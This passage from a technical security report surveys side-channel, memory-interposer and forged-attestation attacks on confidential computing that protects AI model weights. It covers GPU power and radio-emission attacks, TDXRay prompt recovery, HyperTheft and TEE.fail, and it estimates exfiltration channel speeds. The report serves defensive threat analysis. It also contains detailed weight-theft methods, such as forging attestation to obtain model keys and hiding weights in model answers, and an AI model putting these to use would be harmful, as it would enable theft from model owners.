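The attack works because a GPU finishes one step of the network under attack, such as a convolution, before it starts the next. Power drops sharply between steps, so the recording shows where each step begins and ends. The researchers used one neural network to label each moment of the recording with a type of step, and others to estimate the size of each layer. They then adjusted the sizes so that each layer's output matched the next layer's input. They report recovering the full structure of deep image-recognition networks, including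 the 101-layer ResNet101.

Larger batches made the signal stronger until all the GPU's cores were busy, after which they only made it longer. For image networks, Maia and colleagues found that batches of about 64 to 96 were large enough.

The signal depended on the kind of operation, not on the numbers being multiplied. This is compatible with correlation analysis, because a convolution draws many more watts than an idle GPU, while a few switching bits change the power by a tiny amount that a cheap sensor on a cable would not detect.

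### Architecture through a wall

ModelSpy works without touching the machine. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues used a radio receiver and an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack. Components such as the GPU's memory clock constantly emit radio waves, whose strength varies as the model reads and writes memory. The receiver therefore picks up a rough record of memory activity, which differs between types of layer.

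The researchers first trained a reconstruction program on 2,300 network designs, using memory activity logged with NVIDIA's profiling software on their own machines. They then refined it with radio recordings of 260 more designs. Confidential mode blocks that profiling software on the victim's GPU, but this would not affect an attacker who prepares on their own GPU.

The test covered 260 designs that were new to the program, running on five consumer cards from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series. The recordings lasted about 0.12 seconds on average.

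An NVIDIA engineer has since cited the result. A slide in Kaiser (2026), in *If it's shared, it's vulnerable*, states that ModelSpy "Reads model architecture through a wall via EM, 97.6% rate". The number is in the paper, but it means something narrower. It is the share of moments in the recordings that the program labelled with the correct type of layer, averaged over all five cards, with the antenna one metre away by default. The wall tests used only one card, the RTX 3060 Ti:

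| Condition (RTX 3060 Ti) | Moments with the correct layer type | Correct layer settings |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Wi-Fi router one metre from the machine | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Wi-Fi router two metres from the machine | 96.6% | 85.5% |

A wall therefore made little difference. Distance had a larger effect, with the share of correctly labelled moments still above 86% at five metres but down to 42.3% at seven.

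Long layers fill more of the recording than short ones, so a program can label most moments correctly and still miss several short layers. None of these figures is therefore the chance of recovering a whole architecture correctly. Xiao and colleagues also counted how many layers someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each result. The count averaged 14% of the number of layers in the true network. It was 9% for BERT, an early language model, and 20% for ResNet-101.

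These errors may not matter to a competitor who wants to copy the design. The researchers rebuilt four image networks from the recordings and trained them on the same data, and the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. An attacker who wants to recover the weights needs a more exact copy of the design, because a missing layer changes the inputs to every layer after it.

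Xiao and colleagues also ran the older magnetic method on their radio signals, after removing noise. The method labelled 87.1% of moments correctly, and 49% of layers needed correcting. This comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, because its inventors designed it for a clean signal beside the cable.

### Weights from small NVIDIA boards

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes what the researchers believed was the first published recovery of weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small boards for devices such as cameras and drones. They removed the heatsinks, cooled the boards with a fan, and placed a fine electromagnetic probe between capacitors in the circuits around the chip.

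The researchers attacked a version of EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image-recognition network, that had random values in place of trained weights. On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters, each a 16-bit number, from the first two layers. They tested about 35,000 candidates per weight, because trained weights rarely fall outside the range from −5 to 5. The attack needed at most 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, gives about 15 million for the same ten days.

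On the Orin Nano, which is larger and newer, they recovered 316 8-bit weights from the first layer. This needed about 300,000 recordings on average and 3 million at most, which took a day to collect. They could not recover the second layer's weights because each partial sum combined four of them, which left 4.3 billion candidates to test per sum, too many for their computers.

Computing time also limited the attack on 16-bit weights. Once the recordings were ready, extracting each weight took about six minutes, so a million weights would take about 11 years on the same equipment. An attacker could divide the work among many machines. Horvath and colleagues judge that they lacked the resources to extract the full model but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

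The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA, which acknowledged it and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access. That advice does not help a model provider when the GPUs are in a room its customer owns.

### Weights from Tensor Cores and a language model

*BarraCUDA* attacked the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, but language models mostly use Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores on the Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of recordings per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next.

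The improvement came from using the GPU's parallelism. *BarraCUDA* had predicted the power use of only one thread, one of the many small tasks that a GPU runs in parallel. A Tensor Core instruction on this board multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so *Kraken* predicted the switching for all 16 results and added the predictions. The same weight was also used at several moments in one run, and when the researchers combined three of them, recovering one weight took only about 10,000 recordings.

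This attack still required chosen inputs. Each result depended on four weights, so the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero, which left one weight to guess.

They also tested the attack on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on an RTX 4090, a large consumer card. They placed the antenna 100 centimetres away, behind glass, and made 2 million recordings, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs. Each result combined eight weights. The researchers assumed they already knew seven and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 candidates.

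The paper reports this for one weight in each of three matrices. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third, so the attack identified one weight exactly and narrowed the candidates for the other two. If the attacker did not know the other seven weights, the search could grow to 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, candidates for each weight. The paper says exploiting this long-distance leak is "not yet practical".

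The same recordings showed the model's activity much more clearly. Each generated token appeared as a separate pulse, so someone a short distance away could count the tokens in an answer.

| Study | Device | Position of sensor | Recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Several GPUs | Millimetres from the power cable | One batch | Architecture |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five RTX cards | One metre by default | One run | Architecture, with 14% of layers needing correction |
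| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | On the board | Up to 20 million | 9,564 16-bit parameters |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | On the board | Up to 3 million | 316 8-bit weights |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | At the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | 288 8-bit weights |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | 100 centimetres, through glass | 2 million | One 16-bit weight exactly and two approximately, given their neighbours |

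### From these devices to an H100 or B200

*BarraCUDA* argues that the attack would extend to data-centre GPUs at a higher cost, with several probes to cover a large chip. That is an argument and not a measurement. The experiments do test some of the obstacles separately:

| Obstacle | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Many parallel units | Weights leak from a chip with 8 active processor blocks, and weakly from an RTX 4090 | How strongly they leak from an H100 or B200 |
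| Batching | Weights still leak with batches of 16 on the Orin Nano, and a statistical test detects them with batches of 128 on the RTX 4090 | The effect of batches that mix many users' prompts |
| Low-precision formats | 8-bit integers and two 16-bit formats leak | 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats |
| Shielding | Walls have little effect on ModelSpy | The effect of a metal server case or rack |
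| Cooling hardware | Researchers removed the heatsinks for close measurements on Jetson boards | Whether anyone could do this to a working H100 |
| Neighbouring machines | A nearby Wi-Fi router reduces ModelSpy's accuracy | The effect of other GPUs in the same server |

Running many processor blocks in parallel makes the attack harder without ruling it out. If a sensor picked up every block equally and each worked on unrelated numbers, the added noise would make the number of recordings needed grow in proportion to the number of blocks. The Orin Nano has 8 active blocks and an H100 has up to 132, so 300,000 recordings on the Orin Nano would correspond to about 5 million on an H100. An attacker who can run the model freely could collect that many. The RTX 4090 has 128 blocks and still leaked a little about individual weights, though the small model may not have kept all the blocks busy.

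**Batching.** A larger batch multiplies the same weight by more inputs. If the attacker knows all the inputs, they add to the signal. This happened in *Kraken*, where batches of 32 and 128 repeated a single input, which is the best case for an attacker. Inputs from other users add noise because the attacker can't predict their effect. On the Orin Nano, a batch of 16 raised the number of recordings needed from about 300,000 to 500,000. A customer who runs the model on its own premises can fill every batch with its own prompts.

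Storing weights in fewer bits leaves an attacker fewer candidate values to test: 65,536 for a 16-bit weight, 256 for an 8-bit weight and 16 for a 4-bit weight. But if a Tensor Core result combines 16 four-bit weights, the attacker has 2⁶⁴ combinations to test unless they can separate the weights. Compression can also reveal information before any measurement, because software often scales each block of weights so that the largest falls at the end of the available range. *Kraken* notes that an attacker who knows how the weights are divided into blocks already knows one value in each.

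**Shielding and cooling.** *Kraken* states that metal shielding should stop measurements from a distance, but does not test this. The test PCs are also a poor guide to a server because consumer cards have separate memory chips around the GPU, while an H100's memory is in the same package as the processor. The shorter connections probably emit weaker radio waves, which would make an attack like ModelSpy harder. An operator can get past the server's shielding by opening the case, but then has to fit a close probe around a heatsink that removes several hundred watts of heat. *Kraken* warns that removing the heatsink from even an RTX 4090 could make the card overheat and shut down. Maia and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring at the cable.

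A large model may run on eight GPUs in one server. Xiao and colleagues left multi-GPU servers to future work and suggested using several antennas to separate the signals. When the GPUs split every layer between them, they do the same kind of work at the same time, so their combined signal might still show the architecture. In an attack on one GPU's weights, the other seven would add noise because they hold different weights.

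The sampling rate is another obstacle to recovering an architecture. ModelSpy's program uses 10,000 samples per second, or one every 100 microseconds. A GPU that reads a 134-megabyte weight matrix at 3 terabytes per second finishes in 45 microseconds, so the entire read could fall between two samples. Processing a 1,000-token prompt with the same matrix takes longer, about 270 microseconds at 500 trillion operations per second, which gives two or three samples. The receiver records 8 million samples per second, so an attacker could keep more of them and accept more noise.

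An attacker trying to extract a language model's weights may be hindered more by the inputs than by the hardware. An attacker can set parts of an image model's input to zero, but a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the user can't change. *Kraken* concludes that chosen-input attacks will not work against language models. It also assumes that the attacker knows those lists, as when a developer has fine-tuned a public model. In a fully private model, the lists are also secret weights, so the attacker does not know the inputs to the first layer.

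Recovering the architecture of a model running on an H100 therefore looks plausible for someone with access to the server's power cables. The published methods are much further from recovering a useful share of a large private model's weights, even with unlimited physical access.

### A smaller target than the weights

Researchers developed correlation analysis to extract encryption keys, which a confidential GPU also holds. A session key has 32 bytes. An attacker who can test one byte at a time has only 256 candidates for each, so recovering the key would take far less work than recovering billions of weights.

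Loading a model also gives the attacker many chances to measure. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so encrypting or decrypting 140 gigabytes takes about 8.75 billion block operations. The GPU may divide these among several keys and process many at once, which would add noise. The attacker would also need to know the counter that AES-GCM encrypts for each block. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the VM and the GPU each keep their own copy of the changing number this counter depends on, so recording the traffic might not reveal it.

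None of the four studies attacked a GPU's encryption engine, but Nertney's 2023 threat table marked power analysis of session keys as unmitigated. A provider should therefore take such attacks at least as seriously as attacks on the arithmetic. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces its encryption keys automatically and lets users change the replacement policy. Replacing the keys more often while the model loads would give an attacker fewer measurements of each key.

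### Power readings that need no probe

An operator may be able to get power data without attaching measuring equipment, because servers and racks commonly report their own power use and GPUs report theirs to management software. Most of these readings are too infrequent to show individual layers. With a reading every second and a token every 47 milliseconds, each reading averages over about 21 tokens. These readings can still show when a model is busy and roughly how long an answer took.

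Readings this slow are no practical threat to individual weights. A GPU that draws 700 watts while running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights uses an average of 10 nanowatts per weight. If each reading has an error of about 1 watt, averaging the error down to 10 nanowatts would take about 10¹⁶ readings, or more than 300 million years at one per second.

The management controller still receives information about the card's health. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not say whether that information includes clock speed or how often the controller can read it, which matters because frequent readings would reveal the most.

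Server and rack meters measure electricity before it reaches the GPU, so confidential mode cannot affect them. A rack meter also counts the power used by other servers, fans and power supplies, so it is less informative than a meter on one machine. An operator can reduce that noise by leaving the neighbouring machines idle.

The white papers do not mention the power and clock readings that NVIDIA's driver normally offers, so the block on performance counters may not cover them. The host cannot read them because it has no access to that driver, but a customer's plug-in running inside the VM might be able to. The provider can check by querying the driver from an unprivileged account in the VM.

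**Clock changes.** A GPU adjusts its clock to its load and slows down when it reaches its power or temperature limit. A difference in power use can therefore cause a difference in running time that a remote user can measure. For example, if one prompt made the GPU run half a percent slower, a ten-second answer would take 50 milliseconds longer. The effect should be smaller while a model generates text, because the GPU spends much of that time waiting for memory.

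Some evidence suggests that GPU clocks leak information. In *Kraken*, the RTX 4090's clock rose from 2,565 to 2,865 megahertz when the batch grew from 32 to 128. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier attack that worked from a distance, inferring keystrokes from changes in a GPU's clock and voltage. Neither result involves weights. The timing of a whole answer depends on every weight and on the prompt, so it is far less useful for recovering a single weight than a recording of one partial sum.

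### What confidential mode still exposes

| Source of data | What confidential mode changes | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or antenna near the GPU | Nothing | Architecture, and possibly weights or keys |
| Sensor on the GPU's power supply | Nothing | Architecture |
| Management controller | Limits it to "health" information, which NVIDIA does not define | Activity, and more if readings are fast |
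| Server or rack power meter | Nothing | When the model is busy |
| Power and clock readings inside the VM | Not stated | Activity, to other software in the VM |
| Running time affected by the clock | Not stated | Coarse differences between prompts |

Kaiser's slides similarly place voltage, frequency and the "electromagnetic environment" under the operator's control, in a layer below every customer's attestation. They also list timing and resource use as telemetry that confidential containers do not cover. Kaiser recommends giving each customer a whole machine, which keeps other customers' spy programs off it. He leaves physical access as the cloud provider's responsibility, so it remains a risk for a model owner who does not trust the operator.

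A provider can settle the telemetry questions on a test server. It can record every reading from the management controller and power meters, first with confidential mode off and then with it on, and note how often each one updates. If any reading updates many times per token, the provider can run two models of different sizes and check whether it can use the readings to tell the models apart.

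## Testing the attacks on the CPU side

An attacker who can't reach the weights inside the GPU can attack the CPU instead. The weights normally pass through the confidential VM's memory on their way to the GPU, and so does the key that decrypts them.

Published attacks on confidential CPUs have reconstructed users' prompts, produced working substitutes for small models, and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Only the key extraction threatens the exact weights of a large model, because an attacker can use the extracted keys to forge a report and obtain the model's decryption key from the provider's key server.

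### Prompts from the tokenizer

Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up a number for each. This usually happens on the CPU, even when the model runs on a GPU. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hostile host can follow these lookups on an Intel TDX machine and reconstruct the prompt.

The researchers attacked llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. It keeps its vocabulary in a hash table, in which a public formula assigns each string to one of thousands of numbered lists. To find a string, the program searches that string's list entry by entry. In one example from the paper, "Hello" is in list 2,813, where the program reads the entry for "PAINT" before it reaches "Hello". The entries stay at fixed locations in memory, so an observer who sees which locations the program reads can work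 out the string.

The host observes the reads in two steps. First, it temporarily blocks the VM's access to 4-kilobyte pages of memory, using a TDX function meant for tasks such as moving the VM to another machine. The VM stops when it tries to use a blocked page, and the host learns which page it needed. Second, the host unblocks that page and later checks which of its 64-byte pieces are in the CPU's cache. If the VM has just used a piece, the host's own attempt to access it fails in a recognisable way, though the host cannot read its contents.

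The attacker first has to find the vocabulary in the VM's memory. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and roughly 4,000 prompts, so the host also needs to be able to use the model. The researchers estimate that about 120 longer prompts would be enough. Its location in memory stays the same until the inference program restarts, so the attacker can then recover each new prompt from a single observation.

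| Test, with 500 prompts each | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between the true and recovered question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 | 316 |
| Profiles with complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Similarity here depends on how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the result. In the question tests, the researchers used another language model to extract the prompt from the raw output. They searched the raw output for details of the fictitious profiles without using a language model.

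Both models ran entirely on the CPU. Hornetz and colleagues state that the attack would also work if the model ran on a GPU. This is plausible because the tokenizer would work the same way, but they did not test it. Their VM had one processor core and handled one prompt at a time. On a busy server that tokenizes several users' prompts at once, the lookups would probably be harder to separate.

The attack as described requires the attacker to know the model's vocabulary, which a fine-tuned model usually shares with the public model it came from. The attack reveals nothing about the weights, because the VM reads all of them, whatever their values, when it sends them to the GPU.

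*TDXRay* includes a second test that matters more for weights. The researchers attacked an old implementation of AES whose table lookups depend on the key. The test recovered only part of the key's first byte, although the abstract describes it as recovering the secret key. The table covers 16 cache lines with 16 entries each, so knowing which line the program used reveals four of the byte's eight bits. The best method succeeded in all 1,000 runs and took 89 milliseconds on average.

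OpenSSL, the encryption library in the test, disables this table-based version of AES by default. A provider should check that the software decrypting its weights does not use such tables, because otherwise the host could attack the model key.

Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and several AI companies in November 2025. In *TDXRay*, a security announcement from April 2026, Intel says developers can prevent the attack in software by following its guidance on side channels, and it announces no hardware fix. The researchers believe that only a hardware change would fully close these channels, and they note that TDX has no setting to turn off the page-blocking function.

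The researchers tested a software fix, a table whose memory accesses look the same for every lookup. It made lookups between 53 and 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds. At an assumed 5 microseconds each, 10,000 lookups would add 50 milliseconds, so the delay would be small for most prompts.

Switching to AMD would not remove the risk, because AMD excludes the monitoring of page accesses from SEV-SNP's protections.

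### Substitute weights from encrypted memory

Memory encryption on current Intel and AMD servers is deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The encryption between the VM and the GPU avoids this by using a fresh number each time. *Obelix* (2025) explains that doing the same for memory would require the CPU to store a number for every block, which is impractical for VMs with many gigabytes of memory.

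In the version that Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, describe, the CPU calculates a mask *m* from the address *a* and combines it with the value *v* before and after encryption:

*m = T(a)*
*c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m*

Here *T* is the function that produces the mask, *P* is the encryption function, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and *c* is the ciphertext. The formula doesn't depend on time, so writing the same value to the same address produces the same ciphertext. If the ciphertext is the same after two consecutive writes to an address, the host can tell that the VM wrote the same value twice. Researchers call this a ciphertext side channel.

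A neural network produces many such repeats because a common step called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. If a program applies ReLU to −2 and then to −7, and writes both results to the same address, it writes zero twice and the ciphertext stays the same. If the numbers are 4 and −7, it writes 4 and then zero, so the ciphertext changes. Whether a number is negative at this step depends on the network's weights, so each repeat reveals a little about them.

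Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network that takes the record of these repeats from one run of the victim and outputs weights for a different, usually simpler model meant to perform the same task. They did not try to calculate the victim's individual weights. Training took about seven and a half hours on a consumer GPU and used the attacker's own models and data. The attacker did not need to send the victim any inputs or know its architecture.

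| Victim and task | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, two handwritten digits | 94–98% | 87–89% |
| ResNet, two types of chest X-ray | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| ResNet, two types of photograph (ImageNet) | 90–95% | 77–86% |
| ResNet, ten types of photograph, simple substitute | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| ResNet, ten types of photograph, vote among 21 substitutes | 90–95% | 91–94% |
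| Vision Transformer (attention layers only), ten types of photograph | 90–95% | 78–85% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two classes and 10% with ten, so the substitutes clearly work. The abstract gives their accuracy as 77% to 97%, which leaves out the weakest result in the table. An attacker can also start from a substitute when copying the victim from its answers. For the image tasks tested, this cut the queries needed to match the victim from at least 80% of the size of its training set to about 15%.

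The paper names the architectures but gives no parameter counts. In their usual forms, LeNet has about 60,000 parameters and ResNet50, one of the larger victims, has about 25 million. A 70-billion-parameter language model would be about 2,800 times larger than ResNet50. The task would also be much harder. HyperTheft splits a choice among ten classes into ten yes-or-no questions and builds a substitute for each. Llama 3.2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so the same approach would need that many substitutes.

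Most of the recordings were simulated. The tool that tracks individual memory writes on AMD machines did not work with the current firmware, so the researchers imitated it with Intel's Pin, a program that logs another program's operations. They report identical results on the programs that both tools could handle. They recorded the Vision Transformer with a coarser tool that worked with the firmware.

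*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes a much more precise attack, which recovered the first-layer weights of a small network almost exactly from Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. The attack relies on activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, whose memory accesses can depend on their input. An attacker who controls the network's input can look for the point where these accesses change, which gives an equation for the weights.

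Neither attack applies to a model that runs entirely on a confidential GPU, because both need the CPU to do the model's arithmetic. They could matter if the inference software runs some layers on the CPU when the GPU's memory is full. Storing weights in the VM and copying them to the GPU does not produce the intermediate results that HyperTheft uses.

Encryption software in the VM is a more realistic target. Programmers usually protect it by making its timing and memory accesses independent of the key, but *Obelix* notes that such code is particularly vulnerable to ciphertext side channels. *CipherGuard* (2025) cites an earlier study that found these weaknesses in many popular encryption libraries. *CipherGuard* also reports that an earlier software defence made programs between 2.4 and 16.8 times slower on average, even in its most efficient version.

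Intel TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read a VM's encrypted memory. AMD originally let the host read the ciphertext, but later added a feature called ciphertext hiding to stop this, available on its Zen 5 server processors. A provider using AMD should therefore ask the operator which processor generation it has and whether the feature is on. Both protections stop software on the host from reading the ciphertext, but Yuan and colleagues point out that they do not stop someone who reads it from the memory connection.

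### Attestation keys from the memory connection

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC published TEE.fail, an attack in which they placed an interposer between a server's DDR5 memory and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device cost less than $1,000. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier but worked only on older DDR4 memory.

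TEE.fail reads the contents of a wire, so it is not strictly a side channel. But those contents are encrypted, and the attack decodes them by exploiting the same weakness as HyperTheft. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* identifies deterministic encryption as the root cause of all three interposer attacks.

Intel (2025) describes the technique as a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts. An attacker who records the ciphertexts of known values at an address can later recognize when the machine writes those values there again. This works only when the secret has few enough possible values for the attacker to record their ciphertexts. One AES block holds eight 16-bit weights, so a complete dictionary for it would need 2¹²⁸ entries, and the interposer cannot read a model's weights this way.

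Signing keys are easier to attack. Intel's attestation keys use a signature method called ECDSA, which needs a new secret number *k* for every signature. Software usually processes *k* a few bits at a time, so the values it writes to memory along the way can come from a short list. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can calculate the permanent private key *d*:

*d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)*

The signature consists of *r* and *s*, *h* is the hash of the signed message, and *n* is a public constant. One successful observation can therefore let an attacker forge any number of later signatures.

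In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) says that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must install the device and control the operating system's kernel. A dishonest operator meets both conditions from the start because it owns the server and administers the host, whereas an outsider might struggle to meet them.

The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's attestation service still rated as trustworthy. They also extracted cryptographic keys from AMD machines with ciphertext hiding switched on. This feature stops the host's software from reading the ciphertext, but the interposer can read it without using that software.

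### From a forged report to the weights

An operator with an extracted key can run an unprotected program and sign a report describing it as the provider's approved confidential VM. The report can contain whatever software hashes and random number the key server requires. Because the signature is valid, the server releases the model key to the unprotected program. The operator already has the encrypted model on its disk and can now decrypt it.

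This gives the operator the exact value of every weight. Decrypting the model is the only part of the work that grows with its size. The published power attacks recovered only a small part of a model.

Also requiring a GPU report does not necessarily help, because the operator can obtain a genuine one from a real NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. That report establishes the state of the GPU, but the provider relies on the CPU's report to know that the software using the GPU is in a protected VM. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential VM and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure. This is convenient and prevents some mistakes, but it cannot detect a forged CPU report with a valid signature.

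The researchers used extracted CPU keys to pass attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running GPU workloads outside its protections. Press reports sometimes describe this result more broadly. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, for example, states that the attack "defeats the protections provided by the latest Nvidia Confidential Compute". SecurityWeek explains more precisely that the attackers take the keys from the CPU's protected area and then use them against the GPU's.

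The published descriptions mention no key extracted from a GPU and no theft of a commercial model's weights. The theft described here is inferred directly from the researchers' demonstration that an unprotected machine can pass attestation, since a machine must pass attestation to receive the model key.

The AMD result may offer a more direct route. If a VM uses a private key to identify itself to the provider's key server, an attacker who extracts that key might be able to impersonate the VM after a genuine attestation. This depends on how the provider designed the exchange, particularly whether the key server encrypts the model key with a temporary key that the attestation report covers.

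### How the manufacturers replied

AMD writes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope.

Intel also kept its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Its advisory lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6, the same generations on which Hornetz and colleagues tested TDXRay. A provider therefore can't avoid the attack by requiring a newer Intel processor or the latest firmware.

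Intel recommends a stronger memory integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, for attacks like Battering RAM. That attack makes two addresses point to the same memory, and an integrity check can detect the result. But TEE.fail can work by recording data without changing it, so an integrity check would have nothing to detect.

Intel also advises customers to understand how well a platform is physically protected. An operator can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates during attestation. A provider could then release its key only to machines on an approved list. This would block a forger who extracted a key from a server bought elsewhere, but it would not stop the operator from attacking its own approved machines.

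NVIDIA does not appear to have published an advisory on TEE.fail. Its white papers state that it aims to protect against DDR interposers. A provider should ask NVIDIA whether it still has this aim and, if so, what enforces that protection on the CPU.

### What encrypted links between the CPU and GPU change

Two standards would let a confidential VM and its GPU exchange data without a bounce buffer. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets the VM check a device and then give it direct access to the VM's private memory. They protect the connection to the GPU, but the attacks in this section take place elsewhere:

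| Attack | Where the leak occurs | Effect of TDISP and IDE |
|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | The tokenizer's use of the CPU's caches and memory pages | None, because the tokenizer still runs on the CPU |
| HyperTheft | Ciphertext that the CPU writes to main memory | None, because the CPU encrypts its memory in the same way |
| TEE.fail | The connection between the CPU and main memory | None, because IDE covers PCIe and not DDR5 |

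The standards might remove one smaller target, the session keys for the VM's traffic with the GPU. The VM currently holds these keys because the driver encrypts data in software. With IDE, hardware at each end encrypts the connection, so the keys should no longer need to be in the VM's memory. The key that decrypts the stored model would still be in memory, as would the weights while the VM prepares them for the GPU.

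Direct access would also make little difference to what an interposer on the memory connection records, because the GPU's results end up in deterministically encrypted private memory either way. With a bounce buffer, the ciphertext changes with every message, but the driver then copies the results into private memory. With TDISP, the GPU writes them there directly.

TDISP does not prevent forged attestation either. The VM uses TDISP to check the GPU, but a remote provider still needs the CPU's signature to know that the VM is genuine. An operator who can forge that signature can also falsely claim that TDISP and IDE are switched on.

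## Estimating how much of a model could leak

An operator who obtains a model's decryption key gets all the weights at once. Without the key, an attacker has to collect the secret through a channel of limited speed. A provider can estimate how long that would take by asking three questions:

1. How many bits does the secret contain?
2. How many bits about that secret does the channel carry each second?
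3. Does the attacker control a program inside the confidential VM that can act as a sender?

The time needed to leak a secret is the secret's size divided by the channel's speed. This estimate applies only if the channel carries the secret, which it may not do without a sender.

### The size of the secret

A model's 70 billion weights take up about 1.1 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes, at 16 bits each. Suppose describing its architecture takes 20 numbers, such as the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary, and each number takes 20 bits, enough to count to about a million. The description is then 400 bits, and the weights are 2.8 billion times larger.

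Even 400 bits is probably an overestimate for a conventional design, because developers favour round numbers. If an observer knows that a width is a multiple of 1,024 and no more than 32,768, there are only 32 possible values, so specifying the width takes 5 bits. A new type of layer would need a description in words, but a page of text is only about 24,000 bits.

An attacker may need fewer than 16 bits per weight. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight. After some retraining, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. At that rate, 70 billion weights would take about 10 gigabytes, though the paper did not test compression on a model that large.

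The secret is also much smaller if the developer has fine-tuned a public model. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the public weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices to adjust each chosen weight matrix. Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken* that an attacker then needs only the new weights. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, thin matrices with an inner dimension of 16 have 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 weights, compared with 67 million in the full matrix. Adjusting two such matrices in each of 80 layers takes about 42 million weights, or 84 megabytes.

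### The speed of the channel

| Secret | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second | Time at 1 kilobyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 16 bits each | 140 gigabytes | 39 hours | 4.4 years |
| The same weights at 1.15 bits each | 10 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| LoRA weights in the example | 84 megabytes | 84 seconds | 23 hours |
| Architecture | 400 bits | Under a millisecond | 0.05 seconds |
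| Encryption key | 256 bits | Under a millisecond | 0.03 seconds |

These times require a sender inside the VM and assume that every bit arrives correctly. The NVLink channel in *NVBleed* carried 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% of bits wrong. At that speed, the full weights would take 184 days, but more than half of the 16-bit weights would arrive with at least one error. If the errors are random flips, the highest rate at which a sender can transmit reliably is:

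*C = R × (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))*

Here *R* is the raw speed and *p* is the share of wrong bits. The result is about 51 kilobits per second, which extends the 184 days to at least 254.

The table doesn't apply to an observer without a sender. Identifying one model from a list of *N* yields at most log₂ *N* bits, so the attack that picked a name from 20 architectures obtained no more than 4.3 bits. Repeating the attack on the same model would only produce the same name again. Timing a dense layer is limited in the same way, since it reveals only the layer's size.

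### Whether the attacker has a sender inside

A sender can be a program that looks harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how an attacker could get hostile code into the protected area by compromising the computer that builds the VM's software, a developer's workstation, or a third-party library. Attestation would not reveal the change if the provider had unknowingly approved the altered software.

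A planted program that can read the weights may not need a covert channel through the hardware, because it could try to send them over the network. If the provider restricts the network, the program could hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to detect this attack. Covert channels through the hardware matter most when the provider has closed these easier routes.

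Rinberg and colleagues also observe that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be worth having by the time the leak is complete. A channel of 1 kilobyte per second is therefore a modest threat to the full weights of a model that its developer will replace within a year. The same channel could send the 256-bit key in a fraction of a second, so limiting its speed barely protects the key.

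### Why physical attacks don't scale one weight at a time

A physical attack needs no sender, because the chip's power draw depends on the weights themselves. At one second per weight, an attacker would need about 2,200 years to measure 70 billion weights.

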